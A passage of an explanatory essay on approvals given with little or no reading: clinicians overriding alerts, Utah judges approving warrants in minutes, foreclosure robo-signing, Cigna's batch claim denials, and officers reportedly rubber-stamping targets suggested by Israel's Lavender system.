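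Some of the 30% drop could also be arithmetic, since the acceptance rate falls if clinicians receive more reminders but accept the same number. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a reminder that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after it. Users clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the share of appearances that led to a click fell from about 60% to 14%. The median New York clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she received one more and still accepted the same number, her acceptance rate would fall by 24%, which is within the margin of error of the study's 30% estimate. Clinicians may thus accept a roughly fixed number of reminders per visit. If so, an extra reminder would achieve little or displace another, but it would not make clinicians less responsive overall.

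Clinicians may also have had good reason to dismiss repeated reminders quickly, because they had already decided that the reminder did not apply to the patient. They overrode 88% of repeats for the same patient when they had overridden the first reminder, and 52% when they had accepted it. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found a similar pattern in outpatient prescribing, where the odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had previously received the drug.

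Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to read and judge individually, so they used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones. They suggest that clinicians learn how often alerts matter and respond at a matching rate. People in vigilance experiments may do much the same when signals are rare. In both settings, a habit that suits most cases makes the exceptions easier to miss.

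Drug alerts are a poor test of either hypothesis because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for the rate to fall. Repetition seemed to affect drug alerts much as it affected reminders, but the estimate was too uncertain to rely on. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but still accepted only 0.9%.

Such a low acceptance rate limits how many worthwhile alerts the clinicians can have acted on. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* judged that one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. If the same proportion applied in New York, clinicians who accepted 1% of alerts would have accepted at most 11% of those that justified action. This is only a rough guide, since the patients and software differed and a doctor may respond to a risk by monitoring the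 patient instead of accepting the alert.

To test desensitization, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders for at least six months each. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a decline, and later in the season more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Two others rose slowly and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians, who already received thousands of alerts a year, may have been tired of alerts before any of the six appeared.

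### Evidence that doctors respond less over time

In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012), 178 physicians received alerts about patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the share of alerts they responded to fell from about 50% to 35%. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as 2.7% a week, but at that pace the response rate would have ended below 20%. Health Data Management's *Study* reports that the 2.7% applied to each two-week period, which fits the final figure much better. Referrals to the trial fell faster than responses, though some of that decline may have come from doctors running out of new patients to refer.

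Doctors at a Seoul hospital took longer to change. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analysed 2.7 million passive drug alerts shown to 993 doctors over 18 months. Doctors' override rates began to rise after about a year and were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts. If doctors commonly take a year to tire of a system, six months of observation may be too short to detect it. But nobody checked whether the additional overrides were mistakes, so the rise could also mean doctors had learned which alerts they could safely ignore.

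The most direct challenge to the New York findings is a Los Angeles study by Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*. It examined a passive alert that appeared when a patient's answers to a questionnaire suggested depression. The alert appeared in 55,649 visits to 418 physicians, mostly in primary care. Physicians initially responded in 50–60% of visits. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts shown in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and responses to the depression alert gradually declined over the following months. The decline began before a major software upgrade that November and before the pandemic.

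Murad and colleagues then compared the effect of competing alerts in the same visit with the effect of all the alerts a physician had seen in the previous 90 days, and found that recent exposure mattered more. The odds of a response were 62% lower among physicians who had seen more than 720 alerts in that period than among those who had seen fewer than 125. Competing alerts made a clear difference only for physicians with intermediate exposure. Those who had seen the most alerts responded little whether or not other alerts appeared in the same visit, perhaps because they had stopped looking at them. The effect of recent exposure remained when the researchers compared only visits to the same physician, so it does not simply reflect differences between diligent and careless doctors.

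These findings do not fit neatly under either hypothesis. The physicians seem to have tired of alerts as a whole, whereas the New York test of desensitization was for a loss of interest in one particular alert. Workload may also matter after all, since a doctor who sees twice as many patients will see roughly twice as many alerts in 90 days. The number of alerts in a single visit is therefore only part of the explanation, and a system that shows few alerts at a time could still wear doctors down over several months.

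Some studies have found no link between the volume of alerts and the rate of overrides. In van der Sijs's review, doctors in Montreal got alerts on 30% of orders and overrode 55% of the alerts, while doctors in the Boston practices got alerts on 14% of orders and overrode 94%. But the two systems warned about different things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of volume. Bryant and colleagues also found no correlation in two American university hospitals. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reports that doctors there overrode 93% of alerts, which left little room for a correlation to appear.

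Ancker and colleagues cite two smaller pieces of evidence for overload. In a study of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin, experts identified the inappropriate overrides, and the only factor associated with them was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is stronger evidence than a high override rate because it concerns overrides that were wrong. In a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41% with each additional message per week.

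### Removing low-value alerts

If useless alerts make clinicians ignore useful ones, removing the useless ones should make clinicians pay more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues recommend starting with repeated alerts for the same patient. They point to a children's hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts.

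The hospital's figures do not show that the pharmacists became more attentive, however. Suppose they had received 1,000 alerts and acted on 70, an override rate of 93%. If the hospital then removed 500 alerts that the pharmacists always overrode, and they treated the other 500 as before, they would still act on 70, but the override rate would fall to 86%. They would benefit from 500 fewer interruptions but would catch no more dangerous orders.

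Carefully chosen alerts can lead clinicians to change prescriptions. The pilot trial in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* tested warnings about possible errors in prescribing certain blood thinners. The researchers included only warnings based on clear consensus recommendations and tried them out with users first. Prescribers changed the order in 34% of 243 cases, a far higher rate than for the drug alerts in New York. This result does not show that removing other alerts would make doctors read the remaining ones more carefully.

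Hardly any research has measured that effect. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Most relied on the number of alerts or on how often clinicians accepted or overrode them. Ray and colleagues also found no research establishing whether any remedy prevented alert fatigue. They propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, a hospital that removes useless alerts would need to show that clinicians then respond appropriately to more of those it kept.

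Some alerts could be removed with little loss. One hospital, described in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, had been warning doctors that it would be paid less for prescriptions with seven or more drugs. Another alert there told them only that a drug was powerful. Other alerts appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a new patient's home medicines that interrupts physicians who open the list before the pharmacist has finished with it.

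The alerts that doctors override most often are harder to remove. Van der Sijs asked specialists, trainee doctors and pharmacists at her hospital which of 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts could safely be turned off for everyone, and concluded that the opportunities were limited. A warning that is useless to one doctor may be useful to another. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* said that anaesthetists constantly prescribe certain drugs that their colleagues rarely use. The same doctor wanted to be able to silence an alert after seeing it five times. That would remove many repeats, but it would also hide the alert when the next patient might be harmed by the combination.

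## Search warrants in Utah

An American judge who signs a search warrant approves a police officer's request to search a home, draw someone's blood or obtain phone records. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the officer must show probable cause in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Probable cause means more than a hunch, but courts have declined to define it precisely. When researchers asked 166 judges in 1982 how certain probable cause required them to be, the answers ranged from 10% to 90% and averaged about 45%, according to *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025). The person the police want to search almost never knows about the request, so the judge hears only from the police.

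Utah has processed most search warrant requests electronically since 2008. The State of Utah's *eWarrants* (2025), a set of training slides, traces the system to a fatal drunk-driving case in which an officer took a suspect's blood without a warrant. An appeals court overturned the conviction, but the state supreme court restored it. Alcohol disappears from the blood within hours, and officers at the time had to travel to a judge to get a warrant signed.

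An officer now fills in a template on a computer, and the judge on call gets an email or a text message. She opens the affidavit, reads as much as she wants and clicks a green thumbs-up or a red thumbs-down. The system records to the second when the officer submitted the affidavit, when the judge first opened it and when she decided.

Review times are much shorter when counted from the moment a judge opens a warrant request, which the data allow only from March 2017. Earlier figures counted from submission, so they included time before the judge had looked at anything. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* quotes a newspaper report that, on that measure, only two dozen of more than 8,400 warrants took less than a minute. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018) counted from opening. Of nearly 9,400 warrants approved in a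 year, judges had spent less than three minutes on almost 60% and less than 30 seconds on 3%. One judge spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before approving a search of a massage parlour.

### Three minutes for a thousand words

De Figueiredo and colleagues gathered 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The table gives review times in minutes and seconds. The means exclude 17 reviews that apparently lasted more than 60 hours.

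| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. In principle a denial could be quicker, since a judge can refuse a warrant over one missing element but must check them all to approve it. The researchers infer that judges open an affidavit expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. But the measured time for a denial also includes giving a reason, which must account for some of the difference.

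The median affidavit was 979 words long. Adults read non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, so an ordinary reader would need just over four minutes. The researchers compared each approved warrant's length and review time with reading speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute. Many warrants were approved too quickly for a judge to have read them in full even at the fastest of these speeds. In an interview for Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), Hashimoto, a linguist, put the upper limit for skimming at about 500 words a minute. He and his co-authors conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

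An affidavit's length was only weakly correlated with the time taken to approve it (0.069), explaining about half a percent of the variation. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests a perfunctory reading. However, a few extreme values can obscure such a relationship, and the longest approval in the data lasted 43 hours, presumably because a judge opened the affidavit and left it. When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the district, the judge's background and other factors, every 600 extra words added about a minute. Judges do seem to spend longer on longer affidavits, but a minute is not enough to read 600 words properly.

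### Skimming the standard parts

Judges who saw early versions of these results objected that much of an affidavit doesn't need reading. Each one includes template language and what officers call a "hero statement", which lists the officer's training and experience. A judge who has seen hundreds can go straight to the facts.

The researchers therefore used a language model to separate the facts from everything else. The median fact section had 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A judge who spent the median 2 minutes and 50 seconds on an approval could read that section and still have nearly a minute to think about it, so the median review time alone is weak evidence that judges neglect the part that matters. When the researchers asked judges whether three minutes was enough, the judges disagreed.

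The fastest reviews are harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 warrants within a minute, not counting drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The median time for these was 43 seconds, and the median fact section had 438 words. To read the facts alone in that time, a judge would have to read about 600 words a minute, with no time left to decide or click. Almost all the judges interviewed were shocked that such quick approvals were so common.

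Several innocent explanations turned out to account for little of the speed:

- Drunk-driving warrants follow a formula and are urgent. Judges approved them in a median of 1:58, but the median for all the others was still only 3:11.
- Officers often submit several nearly identical affidavits in one investigation. After the researchers removed every affidavit that closely matched another, the median approval time fell slightly, to about 2:40.
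- A judge can quickly check a corrected application that she has already read once. Counting only first submissions raised the median approval time by three seconds.

Judges can safely skim standard wording only if it is not the argument for the search. A study of nearly 250 drug warrants issued in San Diego in 1998 found that officers often used stock phrases where they should have described the facts of the case. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen Utah warrants and found that some officers likewise described how certain kinds of criminals generally behave but alleged little about the suspect. Another officer, who had found a stolen gun under a car seat, got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show.

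They also read 40 of the warrants approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid without knocking, based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. An ordinary reader would need about 15 times as long to read them all. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant did not name the owner or the place, so in principle police could have used it to take such a phone from anyone.

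These cases show that bad applications got through, but not how often. The researchers did not publish an error rate for either sample, so nobody can compare quick approvals with slow ones. They also could not read the denied applications, because the state does not keep them for long, so we don't know what share of bad applications the judges caught.

### The courts' reply

In April 2026 the Utah judiciary answered the study in a statement to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It made these points:

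- The courts had been in contact with the researchers from early in the project.
- Almost a year before publication, the courts had raised specific concerns about the methods and identified inaccuracies in the underlying data.
- They had suggested ways to make the data more accurate, and the researchers had chosen not to make those corrections.
- The courts' own data showed that judges spend about 12 minutes on average reviewing each warrant.

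An average of 12 minutes does not contradict the study's finding that half of all reviews took three minutes or less. KSL reported the three minutes as an average, but it is a median, and a few very long reviews can raise an average a great deal without moving the median. The study's own average was 9 minutes 3 seconds, or 22 minutes 45 seconds with the 17 extreme cases included. To rebut the finding, the courts would need to publish their own median and the share of reviews that took under a minute.

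The complaint about inaccurate data could be more serious, but the statement did not specify the errors. De Figueiredo and colleagues describe one concern that people raised with them at least twice. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they admit that restarted clocks would probably leave no trace in the version of the data they received. The state could settle the question by checking its original logs.

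Such a fault would have to be common to change the overall result, since more than 3,000 approvals took less than a minute. Other errors overstate reading time. The recorded time includes any time a judge spends answering the phone, editing the warrant or clicking through the screens, so it is the longest she could have spent reading. The data also leave out the very few warrants that officers still file on paper, which tend to be for more complicated investigations and may get more attention.

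### Officers who choose their cases

A 98% approval rate can't show whether the judges were careful, because it depends on what officers submit. Officers want quick approval and don't want a court to throw out the evidence later, so the prospect of a judge's review may deter them from submitting weak applications. In some districts, a prosecutor also commonly checks the application first. Judges may therefore see few applications that they should refuse.

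De Figueiredo and colleagues expected most of the warrants they read to be justified, and found that they were. Judges refused or officers withdrew about 10% of first submissions, and judges later approved roughly 70% of these. Some of the refusals probably led to better applications, since judges can send comments explaining what is missing.

But officers also told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. Strict judges evidently influence what officers submit to them, but if officers can wait a few days for a lenient judge, the strict ones may only be sending the weak applications to other judges.

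Approval rates differed widely between judges, even within a district. Some judges approved nearly everything, while others approved less than 80%. If those judges received similar applications, either the lenient ones were approving applications that failed the legal test or the strict ones were denying applications that passed it. The comparison is imperfect because denied applications do not carry a judge's name. De Figueiredo and colleagues assigned each one to the judge who seemed to be on call and left out two districts where they could not tell.

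Review times varied even more. Most judges had a median between two and four minutes, but about twenty had one of two minutes or less, and a few took only about a minute. In one district the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Speed and leniency did not always relate as the researchers expected. On average, former defence lawyers approved warrants more than two minutes faster than other judges, and former prosecutors were less likely than others to approve them. Judges with law degrees were much less likely to approve warrants than the few without. These are correlations, and the courts did not assign cases at random, but they suggest that knowing what to look for may matter as well as time.

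The best way to test for selection would be to compare what police found after quick approvals with what they found after slow ones. Officers must file a list of what they seized, and the researchers are now using those lists to study how often searches succeed. If searches approved in 40 seconds turned up the expected evidence as often as those approved in ten minutes, the case for selection would be much stronger.

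### As fast in 1980 as online

Utah's warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019. De Figueiredo and colleagues think electronic filing contributed by making it easier to apply. They also point to the growing amount of evidence held by phone and internet companies. The rise alone does not show that electronic filing made judges hasty.

An older study makes it unlikely that a faulty clock explains the short review times in Utah. In a 1985 book, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues reported on 84 warrant proceedings that researchers had watched in person, so the result did not depend on software. The median length was two minutes and twelve seconds, and judges decided 65% of the applications in about two and a half minutes or less. The fieldwork took place in 1980, in American cities that the book does not name, long before officers could apply online.

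An officer in the 1985 study who applied in person could answer questions, so a judge might have learned more in two minutes than she could from a screen. The judges in that study may also have been overworked, so it does not rule out workload as a cause. It does show that judges were this quick without electronic filing. The Utah data can't show what difference electronic filing made, because they begin nine years after it was introduced.

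Comparing Utah's districts is a better test of whether workload matters. The Third District, which includes Salt Lake City, received 15,953 of the applications, or about 15 a day. The Seventh, a rural district, received 671, or about two every three days. A district usually has one judge on call at a time. Spending ten minutes on each application would take the Third District's judge about two and a half hours a day, on top of arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions. In the Seventh, it would take less than seven minutes a day. Yet the median approval took around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both districts. The Second was the fastest of the busier districts, at about 2 minutes 10 seconds, and its judges each handled fewer applications than those in the Third or Fourth.

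The number of warrants thus seems to explain little of how quickly judges review them, although it is only a rough guide to how busy a judge was when a request arrived. James Blanch, a Salt Lake City judge, told The Salt Lake Tribune that he was on call for one week about every eight months and used a ringtone like an air-raid siren so that he wouldn't miss requests at night. A tired judge may rush even with only one warrant to read. De Figueiredo and colleagues adjusted for the time of day but published no separate results for it, so the effect of night work remains unknown.

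Habit may explain more, since each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per approval. Experienced judges may have learned to find the important passages faster, or they may have stopped expecting problems. Judges rarely learn whether a search they approved found anything, so they would have had little chance to find out which was true.

Trust in the officer is another likely cause. The same officers return often, sometimes several times in a week, and a judge learns whose applications tend to be sound. As in Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate, a judge who trusts the officer gains less by checking. A Virginia court study from the 1970s recorded one version of this view, that the magistrate should generally issue the warrant because the police know the facts best and a trial will test the case on its merits.

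Trials seldom provide that test. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states, defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. A court can admit evidence obtained under an invalid warrant if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Utah's state court administrator pointed to challenges to evidence as a check on judges, but Steve Burton, who led the state's association of defence lawyers, replied that they were rarely worth the trouble. He was more concerned about people whose homes police search without finding anything. They are never charged, so no court reviews their warrants.

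Hearing only one side would be a problem even for a judge with plenty of time. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. The judge had reportedly signed five no-knock warrants within 12 minutes. A slower reading might have revealed that the affidavit contained little or no evidence to justify entering without knocking. But according to de Figueiredo and colleagues, investigators also found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant, and a judge can't detect a plausible lie just by reading more slowly.

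### Audits, feedback and specialist judges

Making judges wait longer before approving a warrant would probably achieve little. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that a compulsory timer would delay the police, and a judge could do something else until it ran out. They also doubt that courts will raise the standard of probable cause, which is deeply embedded in American law.

The researchers prefer random audits, in which other judges review a sample of past decisions, perhaps with prosecutors and defence lawyers. They would also like judges to see their own review times and learn what the searches found. Audits would check the decision itself, which a time stamp can't do, and feedback would give judges a reason to change habits they may not know they have. The researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend. Blanch told the Tribune in 2018 that he could usually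 review a warrant in five to ten minutes, but the data don't identify individual judges, so nobody can check his estimate.

For the most dangerous or technical searches, the researchers suggest compulsory review by a prosecutor or police chief, or a panel of magistrates. They also suggest giving courts more money for judges who specialise in warrants. Specialists might know better what to look for, but they would see even more near-identical affidavits from the same officers, so their decisions would need audits too. In the interview for Proof Over Precedent, de Figueiredo said that Kentucky had set up specialist warrant courts after Taylor's death, and that he thought it had also introduced random audits.

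Utah's courts have been wary of outside proposals. In 2018 the court administrator said they were open to meeting the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank that had obtained the review times. But when Libertas proposed a reform the following year, the courts objected that there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's constitutional rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). Auditing approved warrants is one way to get such evidence. Máximo Langer, writing about the study on Jotwell, a website where law professors review new scholarship, found its concerns persuasive and thought other states probably had the same problems. Few could check as easily, because the researchers know of no other state that records when a judge first opens an application.

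## Bulk sign-off of foreclosure affidavits, insurance denials and military targets

Some organisations have reportedly arranged approvals so that nobody expected the signer to read anything, whereas a Utah judge who approves a warrant in 40 seconds could choose to spend ten minutes on it. Employees of American mortgage companies swore to the contents of loan files they had not checked. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed claim denials in batches, and Israeli intelligence officers approved bombing targets that software had suggested. The evidence is strongest for the mortgage companies, where a signer admitted the practice under oath, and weakest for the Israeli army, which disputes what anonymous sources told reporters.

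### Sworn statements about unread loan files

In many American states, a lender has to go to court before taking a borrower's home. To prove the debt, an employee of the company that manages the loan swears in an affidavit that the borrower has stopped paying and owes a certain sum. The employee claims to know this personally. If the borrower doesn't dispute the facts, a judge can rule without a trial, so the affidavit may be the main evidence in the case.

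Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC, a lender now called Ally Financial. His job was to check that the documents were accurate and legally justified, but he admitted that he never read them, according to *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* in the ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers. He signed 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which the magazine calculated left him 1.5 minutes for each. That calculation assumes he worked 250 hours a month. If he worked forty hours a week, he had about one minute for each. In a separate deposition, which is sworn questioning before a trial, another signer said that a whole management team signed about 18,000 documents a month.

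Lawyers for individual homeowners exposed the practice. Stephan first answered questions about his work in 2009, when he was deposed in a Florida foreclosure case (*Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*). Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine, was defending a homeowner for free when he noticed Stephan's name on several documents. A judge had already approved the foreclosure and had only to decide the amount owed. Cox questioned Stephan in June 2010 and then told the judge that Stephan had sworn to personal knowledge he did not have, according to the ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs*.

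Cox asked the court to throw out its earlier ruling and sent the transcript to an email list of consumer lawyers. A Florida lawyer then published it on a blog and called Stephan the "New Robo Signer" (Mother Jones, 2010). GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that September, nine months after the Florida deposition. Depositions that summer from employees of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo raised similar doubts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. By December Cox was testifying to Congress. *Foreclosed Justice* (Cox, 2010) presented the affair as a threat to the rule of law.

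GMAC decided how many documents needed a signature and how many people would sign them. To spot a wrong balance in an affidavit, Stephan would have had to open the loan records. Refusing to sign would have held up his own employer's lawsuit. Any errors harmed homeowners and misled judges who trusted the oath. The depositions show that his signature gave a judge no additional reason to believe an affidavit. They do not show how often the figures were wrong, and many of the borrowers had presumably stopped paying, as the affidavits said.

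In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including Ally, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was to go to borrowers as reduced debts and other relief. The companies also agreed to give employees reasonable time to verify affidavits and to stop paying incentives that encouraged haste.

### Three hundred thousand refusals in two months

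Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for certain low-cost tests and treatments. When a doctor bills for one of them, software checks the patient's diagnosis code against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. Cigna pays automatically if the code is on the list and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims. Many states require such a review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

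In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, but they signed in batches and did not necessarily look at each one for that long. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took about ten seconds. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

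Former employees said that Cigna's doctors did not see patients' records. A code that doesn't match the list may mean that the test was unnecessary, that a clerk typed the wrong code, or that the patient had a good reason for the test that the list did not cover. Without the records, a doctor can't tell which. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got a letter signed by a medical director refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test as "not medically necessary", though the test had found a deficiency. On his first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

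Cigna replied that the report was full of errors. The main points of its defence were these:

- PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, and 94% of the claims it handles are paid automatically.
- The check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.
- A doctor in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim, and can resubmit the claim with a corrected code or appeal.
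- Medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and have no incentive to refuse them.

In a further statement, Cigna (2023) said that the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm.

Most of these points concern how much harm the refusals do, but the last concerns whether anyone reads the claims. The 94% figure does not show how carefully doctors handled the other 6%, which would be 300,000 of five million claims. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims.

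Cigna's own estimates suggest that the savings depended on skipping proper review. Processing an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor involved, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, before it added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, Cigna estimated that the change would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than a proper review would have cost.

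Cigna also tracked its doctors' speed and sent each of them a monthly scorecard. Debby Day, a doctor at Cigna, handled a different kind of case, which nurses had already marked for refusal. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that she caught files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Cigna called her a "disgruntled" former employee and denied that its policies encouraged refusals, according to Newser.

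Patients or their doctors bore the cost of wrongful refusals unless they appealed, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee, noted that about 80% of a group of Cigna's refusals to approve care before treatment were overturned on appeal. If PxDx refusals were similar, she wrote in a letter quoted by ProPublica, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. The comparison is loose because PxDx refusals were a different kind of decision and people tend to appeal the refusals they think are wrong.

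Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Under their policies, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because the patients themselves alleged that doctors were using the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the policy's plain language did not allow software to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

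The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' account was true, so his ruling did not establish that Cigna's doctors had failed to read insurance claims. He dismissed all the legal claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the policy terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna produced evidence that insurance claims from three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx, and the patients offered none in reply. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that legal claims over Cigna's duty to its members and over unfair competition survived in part. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm.

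By August 2026 two named patients remained in the California case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the two patients apply by 29 October to represent others. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on how the doctors worked may be more than a year away. A parallel case over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

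### Twenty seconds for each target

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an Israeli army system that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. Intelligence sources said the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt the system's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target.

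Officers used that time only to check that the target was male, according to the summary in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*. The sources also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with a loose connection to a militant group or none. If that rate held for the whole list, the list included about 3,700 people marked by mistake. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man with no link to Hamas, so an officer's approval would not have changed the chance that a man on the list was there by mistake.

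The 20-second figure is one person's account of his own work, and the 37,000 figure counts people the system marked, not people the army attacked. Another source, whom Common Dreams identifies only as B., spoke of "just a few seconds" per target but said that officers had made checks "at first". Officers may therefore have done some checking, then stopped as they came to trust the system.

The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-check intelligence. Its rules, as quoted by The Conversation, require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army says the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions.

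The two accounts are partly compatible, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out. Even if a system only gathers data, its output can determine who dies if nobody analyses the data afterwards. The dispute is over what happened between the system's initial output and the strike. A rule that analysts must examine targets does not show that they did, and anonymous sources can describe only the part of the process they saw. Records of what each officer opened, and for how long, could settle the dispute, but the army has not published any.

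Abraham's sources described constant pressure from above for more targets, so an officer who stopped to investigate would have been working against his commanders' demands. An Israeli intelligence official told Middle East Eye in 2023 that it was "not feasible at all" for people to review every target, according to The Conversation. People wrongly marked as targets suffered the consequences, as did anyone in their homes. They could not appeal against a strike, whereas a court can reopen a foreclosure and an insurer can pay a claim late. In the September 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

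### Approval that is nominal by design

Doctors who override alerts unread have usually read some in the past, before their attention wore out. If the reports are right, the mortgage and insurance signers' work never included reading. The table shows how long each workload would have taken at the reported pace and at five minutes per item. Five minutes is arbitrary, and verifying a military target could take far longer.

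| Workload | Items | Reported time per item | Total at that pace | Total at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan, one month | 10,000 documents | 1.5 minutes | 250 hours | 833 hours |
| One Cigna medical director, two months | 121,000 refusals | 1.2 seconds | 40 hours | 10,083 hours |
| Lavender's list, first weeks of the war | Up to 37,000 people | 20 seconds | 206 hours | 3,083 hours |

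A full-time employee works about 173 hours a month. At five minutes per case, GMAC would have needed about five people to do Stephan's job, the Israeli army 18 analysts for a month, and Cigna 29 doctors in place of one. The army could surely have found the analysts, and Muney said that reviewing each refusal would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Lack of time was partly the organisations' own choice, because reading each case would have been more expensive or slower and they could get the signature without it.

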